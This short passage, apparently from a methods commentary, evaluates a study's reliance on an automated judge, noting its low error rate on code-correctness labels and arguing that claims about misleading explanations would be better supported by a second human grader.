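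The researchers kept the judge after examining the disagreements as well as the statistics. That was reasonable for their main question, whether the code estimates the right quantity, because the judge made one mistake in 105 there. The same evidence would be a weaker basis for the study's claims about misleading explanations, which depend on the two measures in the bottom rows. A second human grader would have helped, because with only one author's labels, the researchers can't tell whether the newer responses were harder for the judge or more ambiguous.
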